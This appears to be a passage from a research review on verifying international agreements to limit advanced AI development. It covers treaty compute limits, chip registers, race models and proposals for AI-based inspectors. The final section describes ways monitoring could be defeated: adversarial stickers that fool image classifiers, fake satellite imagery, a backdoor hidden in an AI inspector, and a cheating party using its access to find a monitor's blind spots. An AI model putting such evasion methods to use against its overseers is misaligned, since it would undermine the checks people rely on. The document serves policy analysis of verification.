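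The International Atomic Energy Agency already schedules inspections around something like the breakout condition. It inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn that material into a weapon. Critics say these intervals are out of date because modern enrichment is faster. Inspection intervals under an AI agreement would also become out of date whenever research sped up.

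Inspectors can learn something even from false declarations, because a state that has to describe its programme in detail may contradict itself. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the purpose listed in the shipping documents was acid filtration. The agency concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor, but only several years after Israel had bombed the site. Inspectors could run similar checks on the salaries, electricity bills and results of a fake AI programme, but they too might find a contradiction too late for it to help.

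Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties with AI would be no worse than those governments overcame with nuclear weapons. He recommends starting with a limited verification system that governments could expand quickly, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. However, the weaker systems improved partly because they failed, and the world could tolerate those failures because none of the secret programmes they missed had produced a bomb. If an AI verification system missed a successful intelligence explosion, governments might not get a chance to improve it.

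### What else would the inspectors learn?

Even a perfect inspection can give rivals information to use against the country that hosts it. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to reveal enough about its weapons to prove that it is complying, without revealing so much that it becomes vulnerable. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements, so two states that would each gain from a treaty go on arming.

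The 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban were partly about this problem. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. If one of 20 suspicious events in a year had been a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 15% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 35% chance. Each government chose its number based on how much doubt and how much spying it would accept, rather than on science. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

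Some technologies are harder to inspect than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how civilian uses affect the prospects for arms control. Daley takes two cases from their work. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise from a satellite. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside a factory full of legitimate commercial secrets.

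An AI data centre is between the two. It is easy to see from outside, but the same chips may serve a chatbot company, an intelligence agency and a weapons laboratory. To find out whether a training run had broken the rules, an inspector might ask how many chips it used, how they were connected and what they were doing. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works.

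Daley thinks this could become a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. He suggests building monitoring equipment that reports only what inspectors need to know and lets the inspected country check what was reported. For example, chips could use cryptography to prove how they had been used without disclosing the details of the training. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that the method would work against a hostile state's spies.

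Daley also warns that an AI agreement can't wait as long for its detection technology as the nuclear test ban did. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for detecting nuclear explosions before governments signed a comprehensive ban. He recommends that laboratories, chip makers and governments start joint trials before negotiators settle into fixed positions.

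### Counting chips

Shulman and Armstrong's contrast between AI and nuclear weapons has weakened since 2011. Companies now train the leading AI models on thousands of specialised chips, most of which come from Taiwan. The largest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city, and satellites can photograph their cooling equipment and power lines. Miller's twenty engineers would now need a data centre like that, and a government that wanted to show inspectors a fake programme would need a second one.

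In some ways, though, chips are harder for inspectors to monitor than uranium. They give off no radiation, many of them do harmless commercial work, and an inspector who finds one does not yet know what it is computing. A finished model is also much easier to copy than a bomb.

Existing proposals differ mainly in how much they would require of governments. Daley examines a modest agreement under which the United States and China would notify each other before any training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. This would give each side warning without making either stop. Baker focuses on checking compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises Plan A, a full pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race, stop in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts,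 and start again in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from Shulman's old institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

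The draft sets limits on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which it counts in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The main limit is lower than the amount of training compute some companies already use. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the limit low to leave a margin for error.

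To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of AI chips to declared sites. The rule would cover any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would list the location, type and serial numbers of the chips, and update the list at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors certified its destruction.

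A laboratory that wanted to do a medium-sized training run would have to hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data, which they could not take away. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so either country could stop it. Small groups of chips could stay outside the system because they would be too slow to matter. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

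Finding hidden chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, electricity use, satellite images, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. They expect intelligence agencies to already know where the large data centres are. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, because each country would assume the other was hiding something.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade the inspectors. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Medium-sized training runs could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Shulman and Armstrong were therefore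 right that inspectors would have to watch people as well as machines, although they would have fewer people to watch than the argument suggested.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off appears throughout the draft. A full list of a country's AI chips and their locations is also a list of targets. Scher and colleagues regard this as partly an advantage, because other countries could disable the data centres of a government that broke the agreement, but a government that feared a surprise attack would see it as a danger. Scher and colleagues also admit that inspections could leak sensitive information.

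### Why a fixed limit wears away

A fixed limit on computing power constrains developers less as researchers find ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. If that continued, after three years a developer within the limit could achieve what had once taken 27 times as much computing (3 × 3 × 3). If the FLOP needed fell to a sixth each year instead, the figure would be 216.

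At the slower rate, a laboratory could train a model as capable as DeepSeek's V3 without exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP after about one year. Hidden chips would become more dangerous for the same reason. Today, a government would need about 3,200 H100s running at full speed for a year to secretly train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit. The table shows how many it would need to train an equally capable model later.

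| Years from now | Computing needed falls 3 times a year | Computing needed falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 chips | 3,200 chips |
| 1 | 1,070 | 530 |
| 2 | 360 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 15 |

Real training runs are slower, so the true numbers would be higher, but the trend would hold. After three years at the faster rate, the chips would fit within the draft's allowance for unmonitored groups. A fake programme would then be nearly as cheap as Miller imagined.

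This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, though they say this is normally a bad idea. If the restrictions reduced the annual gain in efficiency from 3 times to 1.5 times, a fixed limit on computing would permit the equivalent of about 3.4 times as much computing after three years, instead of 27 times. But progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average hides. By the estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery in a secret laboratory could undo about two years of planning without warning.

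The treaty's chief official could respond by lowering the limits immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, both the United States and China would have to agree to keep the lower limits, and a country benefiting from the higher limits could refuse.

Some progress may not involve a large training run. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by doing more computing when people use them. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement depends on training staying expensive and may stop working if governments wait too long.

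### An agreement with a clock

In a November 2026 paper, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examined how a pause could also become less secure as the number of chips grows. In his scenario, two countries stop improving their AI, with one six months behind the other, but both keep building data centres. A country that cheats later in the pause has more computing power, so it needs less time to catch up.

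Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with its paused rival, which is longer than its original lag because it has less to copy as it gets closer. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret project would therefore find one started on the first day in time, but not one started a year later, although neither country's best AI has changed in the meantime.

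Faster detection costs money, and Gan works out when it would cost more than the agreement is worth. In his example, each country scores 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats successfully scores 3.2, and one that gets caught in time falls back to 1.0. Cheating stops paying once the chance p of getting caught is high enough that

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5,

which means that p must be at least 32%. As the time available gets shorter, inspectors have to work harder to keep p at this level. With Gan's chosen costs, they need at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9 of the pause, after which both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections.

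| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| Response takes two months after detection | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equally good safety research | 25.5 |

Plan A's five-year pause would need cheaper monitoring or other help to pass this test. The test is also harder to pass when countries are evenly matched. If the country that is behind has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months from the start, and the agreement is never worthwhile at Gan's original price.

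Gan had no evidence for how much governments value winning or surviving, so he chose values to illustrate his model, and the resulting dates are not forecasts. His standard for success is also lower than MIRI's. A 32% chance of catching a cheat may be enough to make cheating not worthwhile, but a government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Scher and colleagues say that a breakout to superintelligence must not happen even once. Reducing the cheat's chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much inspection effort, which would cost more than either country in Gan's example gains from cooperating.

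However, his model may exaggerate how much a country gains by cheating to catch up. In one of his simulations, a country overtakes its paused rival, but the rival restarts after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced AI first. In that case, cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it allows a disarming strike.

The model also leaves out improvements in training efficiency. If efficiency tripled each year during the pause, and had the same effect as extra chips, efficiency and chip growth together would multiply effective computing power by 12 each year. Gan's supplementary results include a slightly faster case, in which it doubles every three months and so grows 16-fold each year. In that case, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 10.9 months.

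Gan's clock would stop if neither country added computing power during the pause. Scher and colleagues discuss going further by shutting down both existing chips and the industry that makes them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose a milder agreement so that people could keep using today's AI. It relies on strong inspections and governments willing to enforce the rules.

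Their choice leaves large declared data centres on the territory of any government that might later decide to cheat. Such a government could openly expel the inspectors and start training. D would then be close to zero, and the other countries would have to disable the data centres before training finished.

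## Would knowing more about rivals make the race safer?

Inspectors would tell each government how advanced its rivals' AI was, and a government that found a rival close behind might take fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of such a race. In their model, the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'.

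### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

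µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the most capable careful team by doing this. If µ is 10, dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's success is. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

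Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They suggested that teams might reach it step by step, each reducing its precautions a little because the others had reduced theirs. They worked out the equilibrium when nobody knows any team's capability, when each team knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's.

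### Teams that know nothing

If no team knows even its own capability, they all face the same decision and choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to it, and letting an equally safe rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is se and the team gains seε/µ. But its AI is now slightly less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

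se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, where n is the number of teams, the teams choose total safety (s = 1). Otherwise they choose s = µ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). When µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose total safety and there is no risk, but five teams choose s = 0.4, which makes the risk 60%. Each of the five would have won only one time in five anyway, so it loses less by making its AI unsafe than one of two teams would.

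In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was nearly true that teams did not know their own capability, because organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build. This is less true now that companies can compare their models with their rivals' on public tests.

### Teams that know their own strength

A team that knows only its own capability x takes fewer risks if x is high. A strong team will probably win anyway, so an unsafe AI would cost it a great deal. A weak team will probably lose unless it gambles. With k = en − e + 1, the equilibrium choice is

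s = x/k, up to a maximum of 1.

The more capable team still wins every time, because x − s rises with x. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, k is 2, so a team with a capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9, and one with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. The more capable team has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety level is 2/3 and the risk is 33%. In general, the risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

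### Teams that know everything

When all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader wins, but it can't take so many precautions that the second team would gain by taking fewer and overtaking it.

Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. The second team can win by choosing just under 0.5, which is worth almost 0.5 to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth only 0.4 (half of 0.8). It therefore undercuts. If the leader chooses 0.6, the second team would have to go below 0.3 to win, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.3, so it gains nothing by undercutting. The leader can be exactly this safe and no safer:

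s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If the gap is small, the leader has to take almost as much risk as a team with no precautions. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is larger, the risk is that amount plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

### Comparing the risks

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | Teams | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
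|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but openness is sometimes safer than private knowledge. In the last row, a team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above 1/3, because even the strongest possible team has little skill to rely on. If capabilities are public, a leader who is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.4. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, openness is safer than private knowledge when µ is below about 1.7.

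At higher values of µ, private knowledge is safer. A disaster under private knowledge requires every team to be weak, since a strong one would win and be careful. Under openness, a disaster only requires the best two teams to be close in capability, which is much more common. With two teams and e = 1, raising µ from 10 to 20 cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.3% under private knowledge and from 9.7% to 4.9% under openness.

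Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but private knowledge can reverse this too. At enmity of 0.5 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44%. At µ = 5, the same increase lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. The three writers still thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to influence the number of teams.

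A newer model, in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), supports them on this point. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The paper finds that once a market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. It also finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a disaster more likely if anyone succeeds.

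### What would an inspector's report do?

An inspector who reports a rival's capability moves the race from private to public knowledge. The effect depends on the capability reported. The table shows three possible pairs of teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
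| 1.5 | 0.3 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% | 70% |

In the first pair, the leader had thought it was probably well ahead, and learning the truth makes it abandon most of its precautions. In the second, the leader learns that it has no serious competitor and can take every precaution. Governments could not solve the problem by publishing only the reassuring reports, because everyone would soon take a missing report as bad news.

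Armstrong and his co-authors suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when skill matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They added in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. This matters because an agreement could take the teams out of the equilibrium altogether. Five teams that know nothing, with µ = 2 and e = 1, each expect a payoff of 0.08, compared with 0.2 if all five were totally safe.

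A simple calculation shows how much this footnote could matter. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, openness raises the risk from 33% to 42%. If openness also gives the teams a chance q of reaching an agreement that removes the risk entirely, while secrecy gives them none, the risk under openness is 42% × (1 − q), which is lower than 33% if q is more than 20%. Secrecy also has drawbacks that the model leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that secrecy would make public debate about the dangers harder.

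Inspectors could also report on a rival's precautions, such as which tests it runs and whether it acts on the results. The 2013 model leaves this out, because its teams can work out what safety level a rival ought to choose but never observe or respond to the actual level. A register of chips would mostly reveal capability. A report that a rival was being careful would remove one reason for cutting corners, although a government that wanted to win whatever the risk might see the rival's caution as an opportunity.

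*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a situation closer to this one, in which two developers compete over many rounds. If one is caught ignoring safety, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing for that round. If ignoring safety would otherwise double a developer's earnings, a chance of exposure above 50% makes it unprofitable. But this penalty depends on customers rejecting the product, so it would not apply to a secret military programme, which has no customers.

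### What the model leaves out

In the model's safest result under openness, everyone knows that the leader is far ahead, and the leader takes no risks. Teams in the model cannot attack each other, so the second team simply loses, with a payoff of zero at e = 1. A real state in that position might launch the kind of preventive attack that Miller imagined, so revealing a large gap could prevent an accident but lead to war.

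The model also assumes that every team feels the same enmity. This is easy to relax in the public case, because the second team's enmity affects the leader's safety level and the leader's own enmity does not. If the gap is 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2 when the second team's enmity is 1, but 0.8 when it is 0.25. A leader who wants to be careful should therefore try to make its own victory less frightening to the second team.

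Sharing the prize is one way to do that. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the 2013 model to study a promise by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses a similar measure, W, of how much better winning is than losing. It assumes that a country that races has an 85% chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff would be only 0.85 even if racing guaranteed victory. Two evenly matched countries that both observe a moratorium would each have an expected payoff of 1 − W/2, so neither has a reason to break it if W is below 0.3.

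The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Real teams test unfinished systems, and a losing team's test might go wrong too. Each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, whereas a real laboratory could slow down if its own results frightened it. The model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead.

### Adding luck

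Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, changed that last assumption. In their model of two states, the state with the higher score has odds of exp(m × lead) to 1 of winning, where m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20. The 2013 model is the case in which m is infinite.

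Luck can reverse the comparison between openness and private knowledge. Emery-Xu and his co-authors set enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, where the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 50% in both cases. In their simulations, openness was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Under openness, most of the danger comes from two states that know they are close. As luck becomes more important, cutting one more corner improves their chances less, so both quickly become more careful. Under private knowledge, much of the danger comes from weak states that don't know how far behind they are, and luck changes their behaviour more slowly. At every level of luck, the race was at least as safe when states didn't know their own capability as it was under private knowledge.

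Emery-Xu and colleagues also modelled a race in which the loser's work can cause a disaster, and found that this makes the race more dangerous. A state no longer gets the full benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If nobody knows any capabilities, luck plays no part, and enmity and µ are both 1, their formula puts the risk at 75% when the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, compared with 50% when only the winner's matter.

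They illustrated the effects of information with historical races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only four, compared with its own 40. Openness might have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 intensified the competition by showing Washington that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond by building any.

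These examples fit the model only loosely. Building missiles faster is not the same as neglecting safety, and none of the three races risked an accident that would harm everyone. The Americans also held a false belief about Soviet missiles, whereas states in the model never misjudge the odds.

Their account of the atomic bomb is more useful because it suggests a race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take and had begun to hide its progress. If AI follows the same path, openness about capability would help most at the beginning and might do harm near the end. Nuclear inspection systems took decades to build up. If AI inspection took as long, it might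 be ready only after reporting on capability had become dangerous.

In 2023 Emery-Xu and his co-authors cited a survey in which experts gave AI an even chance of surpassing people at all jobs by 2060, and they warned against hype about rapid progress. If developers can now predict fairly well what more computing power will achieve, the race is more decisive than it was then, and the case for publishing capabilities is weaker.

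### Races in which the teams can respond

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. They model two firms that keep improving a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

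If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point in every equilibrium. If they find out too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Finding out quickly helps because a firm that stops first can expect its rival to follow soon.

Faster news can also do harm when the firms distrust each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, taking their unit of time as a year, racing would bring disaster after one year on average, and each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is the kind that would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, both firms may be willing to stop immediately, since waiting for proof would take too long. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops.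 If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse even if a large one would help.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can speed up or slow down whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of it. The firms can restrain each other because each knows that if it is caught racing, the other will race too. But a firm may hide a new model for some time before releasing it. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races in secret for eight months gains a lead equal to four months of full-speed work before its rival can react.

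When the danger is low, the firms race even if they hide nothing. When it is very high, they can keep to a safe pace whatever the delay. Between these extremes, restraint is possible only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms let outside evaluators such as METR follow their unreleased models. This would make restraint possible but would not guarantee it, because with any delay, both firms racing is also an equilibrium.

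This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 advice to keep private knowledge secret, though both concern knowledge of a rival's capability. In the 2013 model, a team makes a single choice, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to take more risk. In the new model, a team can also respond if a rival cheats, and the rival knows this in advance. Fudenberg and Koh had companies in mind but thought their results might apply to the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise models the race between the two countries as a series of moves.

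Danger does not encourage restraint in every recent model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a higher shared risk makes rational developers willing to go ahead under a wider range of conditions, even when they expect to lose by it. The difference in results seems to depend on whether a developer trusts its rivals to hold back too, which also decides the outcome in *The Manhattan Trap*. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can expect their rivals to hold back and can find out in time if they are wrong, but states facing the short breakout times of an intelligence explosion might find out too late.

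## Could AI itself monitor and enforce an agreement?

An intelligence explosion might leave governments only weeks to catch a violator, so several writers hoped that AI could help, though they had quite different roles in mind for it. Inspectors could use better technology, such as lie detectors or AI that searches surveillance data, while governments still made the decisions. A country that won the AI race could use its AI to impose safety rules on everyone else. Or people could build an AI specifically to watch the world and hold back more dangerous machines.

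### Lie detectors and AI inspectors

A forum commenter on Tomasik's 2013 essay wrote that Shulman's 2009 paper had suggested "lie detection and other advanced transparency measures" as ways to verify an agreement. Shulman's abstract mentions neither, so the commenter is the only source for this attribution. Tomasik cited the same paper for the point that better government surveillance would make it harder for private developers to stay hidden.

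*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), attributes two more ideas to Shulman, one of them apparently from the 2009 paper. Relatively weak AI systems could search the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping for signs that someone was developing a more advanced system. Machines could also serve as treaty inspectors, with unlimited access to a country's secrets but able to report only violations.

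Miller's president gave up on inspections because nobody could locate twenty engineers, but a few senior officials would also know about a secret national programme, and inspectors with a reliable lie detector could question them. Suppose inspectors test 50 senior officials in each country every year, and an honest official fails 5% of the time. Suppose also that if there is a secret programme, five of the 50 know about it, and each of those five fails 80% of the time. A country with nothing to hide would still have at least one failure in 92% of years, so a single failure proves very little. If inspectors raise the alarm only at six or more failures, an honest country sets it off in about 4% of years and a cheating one in about 66%.

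Those invented figures are generous. Today's polygraphs, which record pulse, breathing and sweat, are not reliable enough for this, and a government could train its officials to pass the test, or hide the programme from anyone inspectors might question. The commenter also doubted that governments would tolerate such methods "even when the future of the galaxy is at stake". A minister questioned under a lie detector might reveal war plans and negotiating positions as well as the truth about AI.

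Shulman's machine inspector is meant to avoid that problem. If it gives one yes-or-no answer a month, even a spy who had tampered with it could extract only 12 bits a year, less than it takes to spell out three random letters. A spy could still use one of those bits to learn something important, such as whether a country's submarines were at sea. When the inspector reports a violation, other governments will want evidence before they act, so it will have to reveal more at the point when the accused country objects most.

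All the parties would have to trust the same AI. The inspected country must be sure that it can't reveal anything except violations, and the other countries must be sure that it won't miss one. Its builder could have hidden a backdoor in it, and its host could tamper with it. Governments that can't agree on who should build the cameras for a human inspection team will not find it easier to agree on who should train an AI.

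Sotala and Yampolskiy report Walker's argument that people would sabotage a system for monitoring the whole population if it invaded their privacy too much. Walker suggested that the system could automatically edit people out while leaving bombs visible. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought nobody could make this work, because researchers had identified individuals in many supposedly anonymous datasets. They also doubted that political opinion would support such surveillance for the sake of AGI alone. But they pointed out that advanced research usually needs large investments, which less elaborate surveillance might detect. The size of today's data centres supports this last point.

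### Better monitoring is also better spying

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, extends Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections to new technology. It distinguishes what a country can observe from outside without permission from what it can observe only with the other side's consent. Small satellites are mostly used for the first kind of observation. A government already expects them to photograph its bases, so a treaty that relies on these satellites reveals no extra secrets, and the article concludes that they make agreements more likely.

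For monitoring that needs consent, the article introduces the idea of "demonstrable control". The inspected state needs limits on what the other side can collect, and needs to see that those limits are real. A fixed camera meets these needs fairly well, since both sides can agree on its direction and resolution. A human inspector meets them less well, because the host can decide where inspectors go and confiscate their notes but can't stop them from turning their heads or remembering what they saw.

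AI does badly on this test. To prove that its system collects only the agreed information, a country would have to reveal how the system works, which it may regard as a military secret. Even full disclosure might not be enough, because the people who train a neural network often can't explain why it reached a particular answer. AI also makes it harder for the host to know what to hide, since a harmless-looking detail from an inspection might become valuable once another country's AI has combined it with thousands of others. The article therefore concludes that AI, on balance, makes agreements less likely, although it would help search satellite images for mobile missiles or seismic records for small nuclear tests.

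A violator could use AI too. At a 2019 event held by DARPA, the American military's research agency, Hava Siegelmann described how specially designed stickers might lead an image classifier to mistake a tank for a delivery truck. AI can also generate fake satellite images. Analysts would probably expose a fake by comparing it with images from other sources, but this might take several days. That delay would hardly matter if a violator needed 18 months to break out, but it could matter a great deal if faster research had cut this to 27 days, as in the earlier example.

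All parties must be able to examine an AI monitor of any kind before they will trust it, but a party that plans to cheat can use the same access to find out what the system misses. The United States faced a similar problem in 1979, when it feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of American reconnaissance satellites, and members of Congress asked whether the satellites could still verify the SALT II treaty. The article suggests using well-known or even outdated technology, so that both sides understand what it can reveal. This advice suits cameras better than AI, because older AI systems are usually easier to fool.

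The 2021 judgement may be too pessimistic in one respect. Its argument about secret algorithms applies mainly to systems that one country develops for its own intelligence agencies. Two countries could build an inspection system together, from published methods, and run it on equipment that both had checked. They would still not fully understand the system's reasoning, but neither would have to trust the other's secret algorithms.

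They might not want to, however. The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory, using agreed sensors and flight paths that the host could observe. The United States left in November 2020, after critics claimed that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure. Many experts doubted this claim, but it still influenced the political debate.

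### How much of this exists?

Monitoring by satellite is the closest to practical use, because the superpowers have relied on it since their arms agreements of 1972. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose replacing on-site inspectors with remote sensing in a future nuclear agreement, an approach they call "Cooperative Technical Means". The Federation of American Scientists, which published their report, pointed out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, would expire in February 2026 with no option for renewal. The two countries would then lose both the limits and their agreed ways of exchanging information about their arsenals.

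Their plan is still a proposal, and it concerns objects that a satellite can see. Satellites could help to find data centres under an AI agreement, but their images would not show what the chips are computing. To learn that, inspectors would need a way to examine confidential code and models without taking the secrets with them.

Shulman's idea of a machine inspector has come back for this purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could evaluate a secret model and reveal only whether it met the rules. Inspectors could then check properties that no simple measurement captures, such as whether a model was dangerously good at AI research. The report says the method depends on "favorable developments" in AI technology. It expresses more confidence in interviews and whistleblowers, which have a long record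 in other fields.

So far, researchers have tested only small parts of such a system, in the six limited tasks that Daley described. Nobody has shown that a complete system would keep its secrets or give honest answers if an intelligence agency had months of access and tried to corrupt it.

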